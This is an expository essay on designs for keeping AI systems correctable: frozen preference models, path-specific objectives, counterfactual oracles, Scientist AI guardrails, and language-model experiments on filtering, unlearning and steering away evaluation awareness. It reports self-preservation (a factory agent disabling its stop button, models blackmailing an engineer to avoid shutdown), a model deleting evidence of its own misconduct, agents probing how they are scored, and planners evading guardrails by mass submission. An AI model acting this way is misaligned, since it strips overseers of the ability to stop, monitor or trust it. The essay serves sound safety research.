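The same leak can therefore be harmless in a short task and dangerous in a long one. Designers can compensate by making the switch harder to disable. If cutting the cable took ten steps instead of one, the threshold for the 100-step run would return to 40%.

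## Designs that keep knowledge of people apart from planning

A capable system will probably learn about the people around it even if its designers don't want it to. Designers can accept this and control how the system uses what it learns. In some designs, one part models people in detail, and the part that chooses actions receives only a score or a crude summary. Other designs confine the planner to subjects that don't involve people, or do without a planner.

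### Preferences that stay fixed during a plan

*Agent Incentives* proposes a design for a recommender that can gain clicks by changing its user's opinions: learn a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and score the recommendations with the frozen model. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of gardening posts and 30% of political posts, but a week of political posts would raise the political rate to 80%. The recommender shows 100 posts a week for ten weeks. Showing only political posts would get 750 clicks, compared with 600 for only gardening posts. The frozen model keeps the political rate at 30% and so predicts only 300 clicks for the political posts, which leads the recommender to choose gardening.

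| How the system scores its plan | Gardening posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks the user will make | 10 × 60 = 600 | 30 + 9 × 80 = 750 |
| Clicks the frozen model predicts | 10 × 60 = 600 | 10 × 30 = 300 |

With the frozen model, the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, so it shows gardening posts. However, if the user gives up gardening for their own reasons, the system will keep showing these posts until someone updates the model.

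Holtman's combination of counterfactual planning with an assistance game works similarly. The planner scores its whole plan using the agent's current estimate of a person's reward function. At the next step, the agent makes a new estimate and a new plan.

Holtman only sketches this combination, but the earlier off-switch example shows how it could remove the machine's reason to defer. There, acting at once was worth 4 on average, and asking a person who always judged correctly was worth 8, because the machine's planning accounted for the answer's effect on what happened next. A planner with a frozen estimate values acting at the average, 4, and plans as though no answer could change that estimate. If a refusal also has no effect in the planning world, asking is worth 4 as well, so even a slight loss from delay would make the planner act at once.

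The person can still stop the machine, even if its estimate is badly wrong. Carey's machine with a sign error ignored shutdown instructions, but it would stop if it were behind Holtman's interlock. Pressing the stop button could also correct a working machine's estimate. If the person always judges correctly, a press shows that the action was bad, so the machine would avoid that action after a restart.

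The combined design therefore obeys a stop and can learn from it, but has no reason to seek correction. Designers could make asking worth 8 again by keeping the planner uncertain about preferences and letting it expect answers to its questions, while still hiding the effect of the stop button. But the answers would affect the agent's score, so it might have reason to control what the person sees, as in the examples of Emmons and colleagues. To get full deference, designers have to give up some of the protection that freezing provides.

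### Effects that do not count

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat the frozen preference model as a special case of a more general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent can predict the delicate part and respond to it, but gets no credit for results it achieves by changing that part.

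To score an action *a*, designers first choose a default action, *ā*, and predict how the delicate part of the world, *Z*, would develop after it. They call this prediction *Z*ₐ̄. The path-specific objective is then

score(*a*) = *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ̄) − *U*(*ā*, *Z*ₐ̄)

where *U* is the total reward, given the policy the agent expects to follow later. The second term is the same for every action, so the agent chooses the action with the highest *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ̄). Designers can predict *Z*ₐ̄ by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule for how that part of the world normally changes, or by assuming that it stays as it is. The last option gives the frozen preference model.

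In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent would have to push them into a river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes the person. If the person's position is delicate and the default leaves them on the path, the short way earns nothing in the agent's plan, so it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way and has no reason to help them out of the river.

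This method could give the factory agent accurate beliefs about its stop button. Suppose the default is to leave the button alone, and the operator then stops half the runs after step 5. The agent can spend its first step locking the control room door or cutting the button's cable. Its choice depends on what the designer marks as delicate.

| Delicate part of the world | Leave the button alone | Lock the door | Cut the cable |
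|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 90 | 90 |
| Whether the operator presses | 75 | 65 | 90 |
| Whether production stops | 75 | 65 | 65 |

In the middle row, the agent gets no credit for preventing the press, but it still gains by making the press useless. The designer can cut that path only if they know about it. In the bottom row, the agent expects production to stop half the time whatever it does, so either kind of interference only wastes a step.

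Unlike Holtman's planner, this agent does not model an operator whose button fails, so it has no reason to guard against her cutting off supplies. It can also prepare for a stop, for example by finishing dangerous work before step 5. But it would still dismantle the button for components worth 15 units. It plans as if production would stop half the time even with the button dismantled, so dismantling is worth 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × 55 = 80, compared with 75 for leaving it alone.

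Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. Their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They tested the method in a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted because even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because they showed users the same topics more often.

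Designers also need a causal diagram of the situation and some way to observe its delicate parts, which is hard when those parts are beliefs. Experiments alone generally can't provide the estimates they need for effects that take more than one step, so they also need a simulator or further assumptions. Deciding which parts are delicate is a moral decision. If designers mark everything the operator says and does as delicate, the agent gains nothing by asking her a question, because it plans as if her response were already fixed.

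A commenter on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* suggests a cruder test that doesn't need a list of paths. A separate system finds the parts of the world model that probably represent people, and the planner evaluates each plan twice, the second time with random noise in what those people do. If the plan then fails, it probably relied on manipulating them, so the system discards it. The test might catch a plan to coerce the factory's staff, which works only if they give in. It could miss a plan to cut the cable, which works whatever they do, and it could wrongly reject a plan to ask them for advice.

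### A genie with crude models of people

Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie restricts the human model itself. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks on its users' orders. Arbital describes two ways to build a behaviorist genie. The AI could detect when a problem is about to require modelling a mind and switch to an approved, simplified kind of model. Alternatively, its designers could use only algorithms they understand, prevent the AI from improving itself, and limit its ability to model people from the start.

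The restriction has several purposes besides preventing manipulation. It would keep the AI from simulating people in such detail that the simulations might be conscious and suffer. It would also make self-improvement somewhat harder for the AI. A similar limit could stop the AI from reasoning about powerful AIs elsewhere in the universe.

To enforce the restriction, designers need a reliable way to detect when the AI is modelling a person, including when it models something that people partly affect. If people had to approve each new use of a human model, an AI that requested one every second would send them 86,400 requests a day. Arbital suggests that the AI might be allowed to model its programmers' intentions in more detail, though not well enough to manipulate them psychologically.

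An agent with only a crude model of people isn't necessarily safe. If the factory agent knows only that its operator stops half the runs, it still compares 75 units with 90 and disables the button. So it needs some other reason to leave the button alone. According to Arbital, designers would still have to solve most of the problem of corrigibility, but the restriction might make this significantly easier.

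In a comment on the article, Christiano doubts that anyone would use such a system or that it would help much. People would have to give up so much capability that Christiano expects them to consider it only if the world were very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed. Christiano also finds it hard to imagine an AI that designers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. Christiano calls such a failure a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble in another way.

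The second objection is strong if the system's ignorance of people is its only safeguard, but weaker if the restriction mainly helps inspectors, as Garrabrant hoped, by letting them treat any detailed reasoning about people as a warning sign. The first objection has become harder to answer because companies now sell AI systems largely for their ability to work with people.

The restriction also conflicts with the need to consult users. Under a list of design principles in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, a system should avoid reasoning about its user, but also get feedback from the user while it works and do what the user means. The commenter who wrote the list acknowledges that such principles can conflict, and proposes choosing tasks where they don't and otherwise having the system stop and report an informative error. People would have to check for themselves that a plan does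 what they want, so the system would have to make its plans easy to understand.

Fixed rules can replace some of the missing knowledge of people. For example, a genie that is renovating a house could ask before every irreversible change, without knowing why its users care. It would then ask about each nail hole, but if its designers had classed painting as reversible, it might paint over a child's height marks without asking. To ask only the questions that matter to its users, it would need a better model of them.

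Another commenter in the same discussion suggests letting the AI learn an accurate human model but plan with a less precise copy. The commenter would also have the AI treat the copy as fixed when estimating the value of gathering information, because leaving knowledge out otherwise gives a system a reason to acquire it. Suppose the factory agent could spend one step studying the operator. Normally, this might help it in later runs, but if it plans as though its picture of her will never improve, studying her only loses it a step. The commenter warns that such edits can still put pressure on other parts of the system to compensate.

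### Systems confined to science and engineering

An AI that plays a video game and evaluates its moves only in a simulation of that game does not need facts about the game's players. The same discussion includes a proposal to apply this idea to science. Researchers could give an AI a closed model of the electronic properties of crystals and have it search for a better superconductor. Knowledge of what people need would stay with the researchers, who would give the AI only the model and an exact description of the task.

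People set the task and judge the results, so they can reject a design or change the specification. They also have to notice what it leaves out. If the specification asks only for a material that superconducts at room temperature, the AI may propose one that is poisonous or impossible to manufacture. The AI cannot make this design look safer than it is, which is the advantage Kumar and Garrabrant hoped for in their transit example.

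In the 2021 discussion with Shah, Garrabrant imagined starting with problems that a computer could in principle solve by trying every possibility, as it could in Go. Harder tasks might require a system to learn general reasoning without copying people. Garrabrant conceded the risk that such a system might reason in ways that people find alien and hard to follow. Shah expected such systems to be uncompetitive because learning to reason from people seems much easier.

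Shah worried that if these systems were scaled up, a far more capable one could quickly learn about people and act against them. Garrabrant replied that nobody should rely on such systems forever. In an example Garrabrant called silly, one of the systems would help invent brain scanning and build a vast computer, where simulated people would work on the remaining problems. Garrabrant accepted that this partly postpones the question of how to build human values into the future.

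How much this worry applies depends on what the system can do while it works. A program that only compares crystals in a closed model can't gain by acquiring more computers, because the model contains none. A system that also manages its own research, requests data and decides which experiments to run might benefit from them. A commenter in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* points out that a system devising an innovative plan has to do some of its thinking without a person checking each step. More books and computing power would help, so it might try to escape its restrictions before submitting any plan for people to judge. Requiring the final answer to be about crystals doesn't remove this incentive.

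### Oracles that ignore their own readers

An AI that only makes predictions can model people fully and still be fairly safe. But an oracle, an AI that answers questions about the future, can influence people through its answers. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but will certainly fail if customers read a forecast of failure and withdraw their money. Predicting survival would be right 90% of the time and predicting failure would always be right, so an oracle that maximises the accuracy of its published answers would predict failure and cause it.

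A counterfactual oracle avoids this by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's design, the system occasionally hides an answer from its users, and the oracle always gives the answer that would be best in those cases. Holtman's version hides the answer only in the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. In that world, the bank has a 10% chance of failing whatever the oracle writes, so the oracle predicts that the bank will survive.

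Holtman's oracle is technically a planner, but its only actions are to display text. Its human model gives the planner a forecast of how people would behave without the answer. The real users can ignore the answer or act on it. They often ask so that they can prevent any danger the oracle warns of, which would make the forecast wrong.

One problem with the blank screen is that people who see it might consult another oracle, and the answer would then describe a world where they had done so. Another is that if real users always receive answers, the learning system has no record of what people do without one. Hiding answers occasionally would provide one. Holtman also suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

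### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more general predictor called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. The theories can cover people and even deceptive AI agents, because a system can predict the behavior of something that pursues goals without pursuing any itself. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, Scientist AI can make its predictions as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

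Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI for scientific research, for developing safer AI, and as a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents. The guardrail use keeps knowledge of people separate from planning. Suppose the factory's planner has no information about its operator and proposes cutting a cable to prevent unexplained stops. Scientist AI predicts that she would lose control of the factory, so the guardrail blocks the action and sends the planner only a refusal.

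Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design further. They worry that a system trained on human writing will imitate human drives, including self-preservation, so their training data separates claims from facts. A report that a stop button works becomes "an inspector wrote that the button works", and the system, called the Predictor, separately estimates whether it does work. The Predictor can therefore report that the button is broken even if every inspector says it works.

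The training also never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. It learns from a fixed set of data, so if the bank fails after a forecast, only a later training run can include that failure. This is a little like MONA, which also keeps an action's later results out of training, but MONA learns from people's approval and the Predictor doesn't. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing its own answers. For the bank, a forecast of a 10% chance of failure and one of a 100% chance could each turn out to be accurate once customers read it. Separate software that people can inspect then chooses between such forecasts by explicit rules, such as preferring the safer one.

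The guardrail blocks an action if it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold compared with doing nothing. The log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. An action that raises this probability from 1% to 5% increases the log-odds by about 1.65, and one that raises it from 1% to 2% increases them by about 0.70. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first action and allow the second.

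Bengio and colleagues also ask whether training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To bring about a serious harm that takes many steps, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such Predictors are rare among all those with similar training scores, and prove that, under stated conditions,

Pr(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

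where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training score, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The proof doesn't establish that either number is small in practice. For that, Bengio and colleagues rely on arguments that coordinated errors are rare and that nothing in the training rewards them.

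The guarantee doesn't cover misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The Predictor might also contain knowledge it can't express in words, a problem the researchers only partly address. They specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

People can also turn an honest predictor into an agent. The 2025 paper warns that they could repeatedly ask it what to do to reach some goal, follow its answers and report the results. If the factory's owner asks which first step will lead to the highest output, the correct answer is to disable the stop button, because that leads to an output of 90 rather than 75. The Predictor does not optimize for output, but the owner and the Predictor together behave like the original planner. A guardrail could block that answer if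 its definition of harm included the operator's loss of control.

A planner could also get past the guardrail by trying many plans. If the guardrail wrongly allows one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a planner that submits 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The planner can also learn a little from each refusal about what its overseers want to prevent. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, so that a system's safety doesn't depend on the Predictor alone.

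### The designs compared

| Design | Which part knows about people | What reaches the planner | What overseers can still do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | A learner that observes them | A fixed score | Update the score between plans; stop the system if it has an interlock | The score goes out of date, and the planner has no reason to ask |
| Path-specific objective | The causal model | Predictions about people, with no credit for changing what is delicate | Stop the system, if designers mark the right variables | Designers miss a path, or side effects do harm |
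| Behaviorist genie | A restricted set of simple models | Crude predictions | Give orders, check plans and answer questions that fixed rules raise | Even a crude model can show what a stop costs, and the system is less useful |
| Science-only system | The people who set its tasks | An exact specification | Reject results and change the task | The specification is incomplete, or a system that manages its own work seeks resources |
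| Counterfactual oracle | Its predictive model | A forecast of what people would do without the answer | Ignore the answer, or prevent what it predicts | It must predict a situation that may never occur |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | The Predictor | Permission or refusal | Define harm and set the threshold | The planner finds a plan whose harm the Predictor misses |

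## What language models show about including and omitting overseers

Most of the designs described so far assume a planner with a world model that designers can edit or seal off. Today's most capable AI systems are language models, which start out differently. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, nearly all of it by people. Representing what people know, want and fear helps the model predict how a reply to an angry customer will continue. The collection also includes a lot about AI, from novels in which machines fight their makers to research papers on off-switches. Later stages, called post-training, turn this predictor into an assistant.

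A language model therefore has a detailed model of humans before anyone gives it a task. But it lacks a separate reward function to consult as it acts and an explicit world model for planning from which a designer could delete a variable, both of which the theory relies on. The theorems about hidden world models suggest that a capable model encodes facts about its surroundings, but not in a form that anyone can easily delete. Developers have to use less precise methods that only loosely resemble the theory's designs.

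| What developers do | Nearest idea in the theory | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Filter text out of the pretraining data | A planner ignorant of its overseers | The model may read the missing facts later, while it works |
| Train a finished model to lose knowledge (unlearning) | Ignorance imposed afterwards | The knowledge may still be inside the model |
| Suppress an internal representation while the model runs | Planning without using a known fact | The edit may remove other things too |
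| Train the model on documents about oversight | A planner that understands its overseers | Training changes behaviour without installing an explicit goal |

### Filtering out text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data describes AI systems that do. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed mainly in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. The researchers replaced the removed text, 9.3% of the pretraining data, with other text. The last two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved badly in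 high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful. The harmful action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers reserved the rest to test whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

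| Model | Harmful choices, situations the documents covered | Harmful choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents, an AI considers the harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model's training data included almost no AI systems in such situations, so the model had little basis for learning how to act in them.

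The differences shrank in post-training but didn't disappear. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the one trained with good examples 9%. Even the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

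This is weaker evidence about ignorance of overseers than it may seem, because the filter removed text about AI, not text about people, and each question described the overseers and what they might do. The filtered model therefore had information about the shutdown when it chose, but lacked expectations about how an AI would react. The factory planner leaves its button alone because it predicts no loss from a press, and the experiment did not test whether a model made such a prediction.

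Choosing at random would produce the harmful action half the time, so the difference between 45% and 51% means little. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain by chance or confusion. Because training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, the researchers did not repeat it to see how much the results varied. They also tested only small models' choices in a single answer, not their behavior over a long task.

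### Whether the knowledge stays out

Filtering pretraining data seems to keep specialised knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about dangerous biology. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of retraining meant to undo them. Casper told the University of Oxford that a model that lacked the knowledge from the start had no basis for acquiring the dangerous abilities, even with further training.

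But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their context, for example in search results. This is a serious weakness if the missing information is about an off-switch. The OpenAI model that considered restarting itself had learned of its shutdown from a Slack conversation, so filtering its pretraining data would not have prevented it from finding out.

Unlearning takes less compute because it starts with a finished model, but the knowledge often comes back. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an attack on a model that had apparently lost its knowledge of hazardous subjects. Retraining it on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a small Llama model unlearn a set of facts. When they retrained it on 10% or 30% of those facts, it recovered many of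 the others. Most of the unlearned models recovered some of the facts even after harmless retraining.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested withstood 200 steps of retraining with eight examples per step. Its own method held up best when the retraining used general Wikipedia text, but not when it used text related to the forgotten subject. If a developer still controls the model, reapplying the same change after each round of retraining takes little compute.

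The likely explanation is that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. One common technique trains a model to do badly on forbidden text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that this leaves the model's internal representations almost intact. An attacker who had the original model could train the altered one to match its internal activity, which brought accuracy nearly back to its original level. A newer method that changes less prominent parts of the representations was far more resistant to relearning. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering during pretraining with a training objective that suppresses the forbidden subject. The resulting models were harder to retrain than models with filtering alone or with later unlearning.

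These experiments removed specific facts or subjects, and oversight would probably be harder to remove. Detailed knowledge of pathogens is concentrated in technical writing that a filter can find, but the idea that someone in charge may check your work and stop you appears in stories about schools, offices, armies and families. Even if a filter removed every mention of AI off-switches, a model could still work out from the remaining text why a factory owner would want one.

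An agent that keeps learning from its work could recover hidden knowledge without anyone attacking it, because ordinary learning is a form of retraining. If a few unrelated examples can revive a model's hidden knowledge of viruses, a few weeks of learning in a factory might do the same for an agent's hidden knowledge of a stop button.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an alternative called modular pretraining on its *Alignment Science Blog*. It confines knowledge with both useful and dangerous applications to particular modules of a model, which developers can switch on or off. In principle, this is closer to Holtman's separation of learning from planning, because the model as a whole has the knowledge and developers decide when it can affect what the model does. Knowledge of oversight would be much harder to confine to a module than knowledge of a technical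 subject.

### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A test is a form of oversight, so a model that recognises one is representing its overseers. Developers worry that such a model may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking, so they have tried suppressing this awareness, mainly to see how the model behaves without it.

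They usually do this by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity as it runs. For example, researchers record the activity while the model processes text saying that an AI is being tested in a simulated conversation, and again for text saying that an AI is talking with a user. Subtracting the second recording from the first gives a direction that seems to represent testing. Subtracting this direction from the model's activity as it runs should weaken its representation of being tested.

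Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, describes experiments with several such directions. The experiments used honeypots, which are staged situations that give the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

| Test | Unedited model mentioned being tested | Harmful actions, unedited | Harmful actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 varied honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
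| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model learned that a scan was about to uncover its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. It normally refused to do so. With the testing direction suppressed, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, so unstated awareness of being tested may have affected what it did.

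Anthropic also suppressed ten random directions with the same strength, and these caused no harmful actions, so general damage to the model probably does not explain the whole effect. Anthropic does not rule out that some of the steering weakened the model's reasoning, however, and the test-awareness directions might also have partly represented ethical behaviour. Even with those directions suppressed, the model did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took harmful actions in about 11% of the varied honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests. Awareness of being tested accounts for some of the model's good behaviour, but probably not most of it.

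Overseers can deter bad behaviour as well as give a planner something to resist, which is why this result only appears to contradict the theory that leaving them out makes a system safer. Suppose the factory agent can gain 10 units by passing off faulty goods as sound, but will lose 30 if an inspector is watching. It cheats only if it estimates the chance of an inspector to be below 25%. If designers remove the inspector from its world model, it has no reason to interfere with her, but it also cheats every time.

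It isn't clear that language models calculate in this way. Anthropic points out that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the results, because noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. In longer simulated conversations, suppression mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, but did not make it pursue harmful goals of its own. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of a later Anthropic experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, similarly reports that suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

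*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studied self-preservation directly and found that suppressing awareness did not increase the bias in either model tested. Without steering, Qwen3-30B-Thinking showed the bias in 33.2% of cases. Steering it towards or away from awareness lowered this figure to between 22% and 27%, which suggests that much of the change was noise or a side effect of steering.

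Steering may also understate how much awareness matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a marker more often when it seems to treat a situation as a test. Telling the model that the situation was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, while steering its internal activity had a weaker effect. A false statement in the instructions may therefore omit an overseer more thoroughly than an edit to the model's internals, but only while the model treats it as true.

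Developers can also hide a test by making it realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that measurements of the model's internal activity easily distinguished wholly invented scenarios from real use, but not real coding sessions from tests that Anthropic had built from such sessions. The model said it might be in a test in about 6% of the audit's transcripts, usually in the most extreme scenarios, and Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour.

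A model can represent a judge that nobody has mentioned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, a user had come to depend heavily on the model over many months. The model responded well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. The tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". In other transcripts, the model seemed to represent its surroundings as a fake test of whether it would take an unauthorised action, and it took the action anyway. Most of these cases came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic had chosen transcripts that already looked worrying, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

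Training for approval may encourage this attention to judges. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more eager to please also became better at noticing signs that they were being tested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had gone looking for information about how their work was being scored. A system that pursues a high score can benefit from modeling whoever awards it, even if its developers never meant it to have such a model.

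### Teaching models about their overseers

Anthropic's main approach is to teach Claude about its overseers rather than omit them. It trains its models on a constitution, a long document it wrote about how Claude should behave and why. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and explains that imperfect training could have given Claude mistaken values without Claude noticing. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to have a similar understanding.

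Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this kind of training on tasks where earlier models had behaved very badly. In one fictional scenario, an AI learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. One reasoned that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not pursue its goal afterwards, as the theory predicts a planner would.

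But Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was pretraining. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on patterns from its pretraining text. It continued the scenario as if it were the start of a dramatic story, acting as an AI in fiction might. In a related test about sabotaging research, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A model can thus write a planner's argument for resisting shutdown because its training text contained such arguments, without comparing expected rewards.

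The most direct remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This lowered the average rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding careful ethical reasoning to the examples lowered it to about 3%. A different set of examples, in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, lowered it to about 1% with far less text. As the last step in preparing this advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and without that step the rate was 19%.

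The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories in which AI systems behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The model learned the constitution's content better from documents than from question-and-answer chats. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning, at least in the training environments they tried. Like Tice and colleagues, they found that text about well-behaved AI can change a model's behavior in situations the text doesn't describe.

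After the advice training, one model explicitly considered blackmail and rejected it. It accepted being wiped because the company's leaders had authorised the decision, even though this conflicted with its current goal. Its reasoning covered its overseers, the shutdown and what the shutdown would mean for its goal, so neither ignorance nor indifference explains the response, which is more like that of the dog that drops what it has found because its owner tells it to.

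How far the lesson extends is less clear. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests improved the scores without improving behaviour in separate audits, so it could hide a problem instead of solving it. The models also gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what they believe, a sign that they had not fully adopted the character in the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards, and say they cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions in situations they haven't tested. They add that the methods might become less effective as models grow more capable, though they have seen no evidence of this.

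If nothing in Holtman's planning world connects the stop to the reward, a proof about a planner with a fixed objective can cover every situation that fits the proof's assumptions. Kutasov and colleagues have no such proof for their training and can only test more situations. But their method works on the systems that companies actually use, and no one has built a planning world for one of those.

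Developers can also teach a model the reasons for oversight while leaving out the mechanics. A model may behave better if it understands why people want to be able to stop it, but it doesn't need to know which words trigger an alarm. Tice and colleagues generally favor adding good examples over filtering, but they still see a use for filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. A model could use such discussions to infer when someone is watching.

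### The cost to capability

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, leaving out text about AI only slightly lowered the average score on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

| Model after post-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.49 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 0.48 |
| Good examples added throughout pretraining | 0.45 |
| Good examples added only near the end | 0.47 |

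In these experiments, filtering harmed other abilities less than adding examples did. Adding examples throughout training lowered the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 0.66 to 0.55, although some of this drop may have been random variation between training runs. Adding them only in the final 1% of training kept most of the safety benefit: after post-training, the model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when examples were added throughout. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found no loss of unrelated abilities when they filtered dangerous biology out of the training data.

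None of this measures how leaving out *people* would affect performance. The filtered models' training data still included novels, arguments and advice columns, so they probably modeled human psychology about as well as the unfiltered ones. A filter strict enough to remove what writing reveals about its writers would leave almost no writing. The seven tests also didn't include tasks that depend on understanding oversight, such as advising a hospital on how to supervise an AI system or following a company's approval rules. A model with no information about overseers would presumably do much worse on those tasks.

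Suppressing knowledge at run time has its own drawback, because the right strength is hard to find. Anthropic found that weak steering did nothing and strong steering made the model incoherent, so it had to adjust the strength by trial and error, which is acceptable in an experiment but would be awkward in a product.

### Mathematics with and without human models

Some systems do very well without learning from human writing. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry trained from scratch on about 100 million artificial theorems and proofs, and solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems (Trinh et al., *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024). AlphaFold and MuZero are similarly specialised. These systems resemble the planners in the theory more than language models do, especially MuZero, because it searches through possible futures in a learned model. They also come closest to the science-only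 systems that Garrabrant hoped for.

General models have also become strong at mathematics. A version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (Google DeepMind, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025). In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had improved at novel mathematical reasoning. Both models learned from human writing and converse with people, so they have detailed models of people.

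These results fit Shah's expectation that systems without human models would struggle to compete, but they do not show that mathematics at this level requires a human model. Companies have put most of their money and computing power into general models, which they can sell for many purposes. Human writing also contains centuries of mathematics as well as information about people, and training on the mathematics may explain most of the performance. A fair test would give the same computing power to a system trained only on formal proofs, and none of these results comes from such a comparison.

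Mathematics is also the subject where a human model does the least harm to auditing. Mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a language whose automated checker accepts or rejects each step regardless of how persuasive it sounds to a mathematician. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is a much smaller task than judging the whole proof. No such checker exists for Kumar and Garrabrant's transit system, so people have to judge the entire design.
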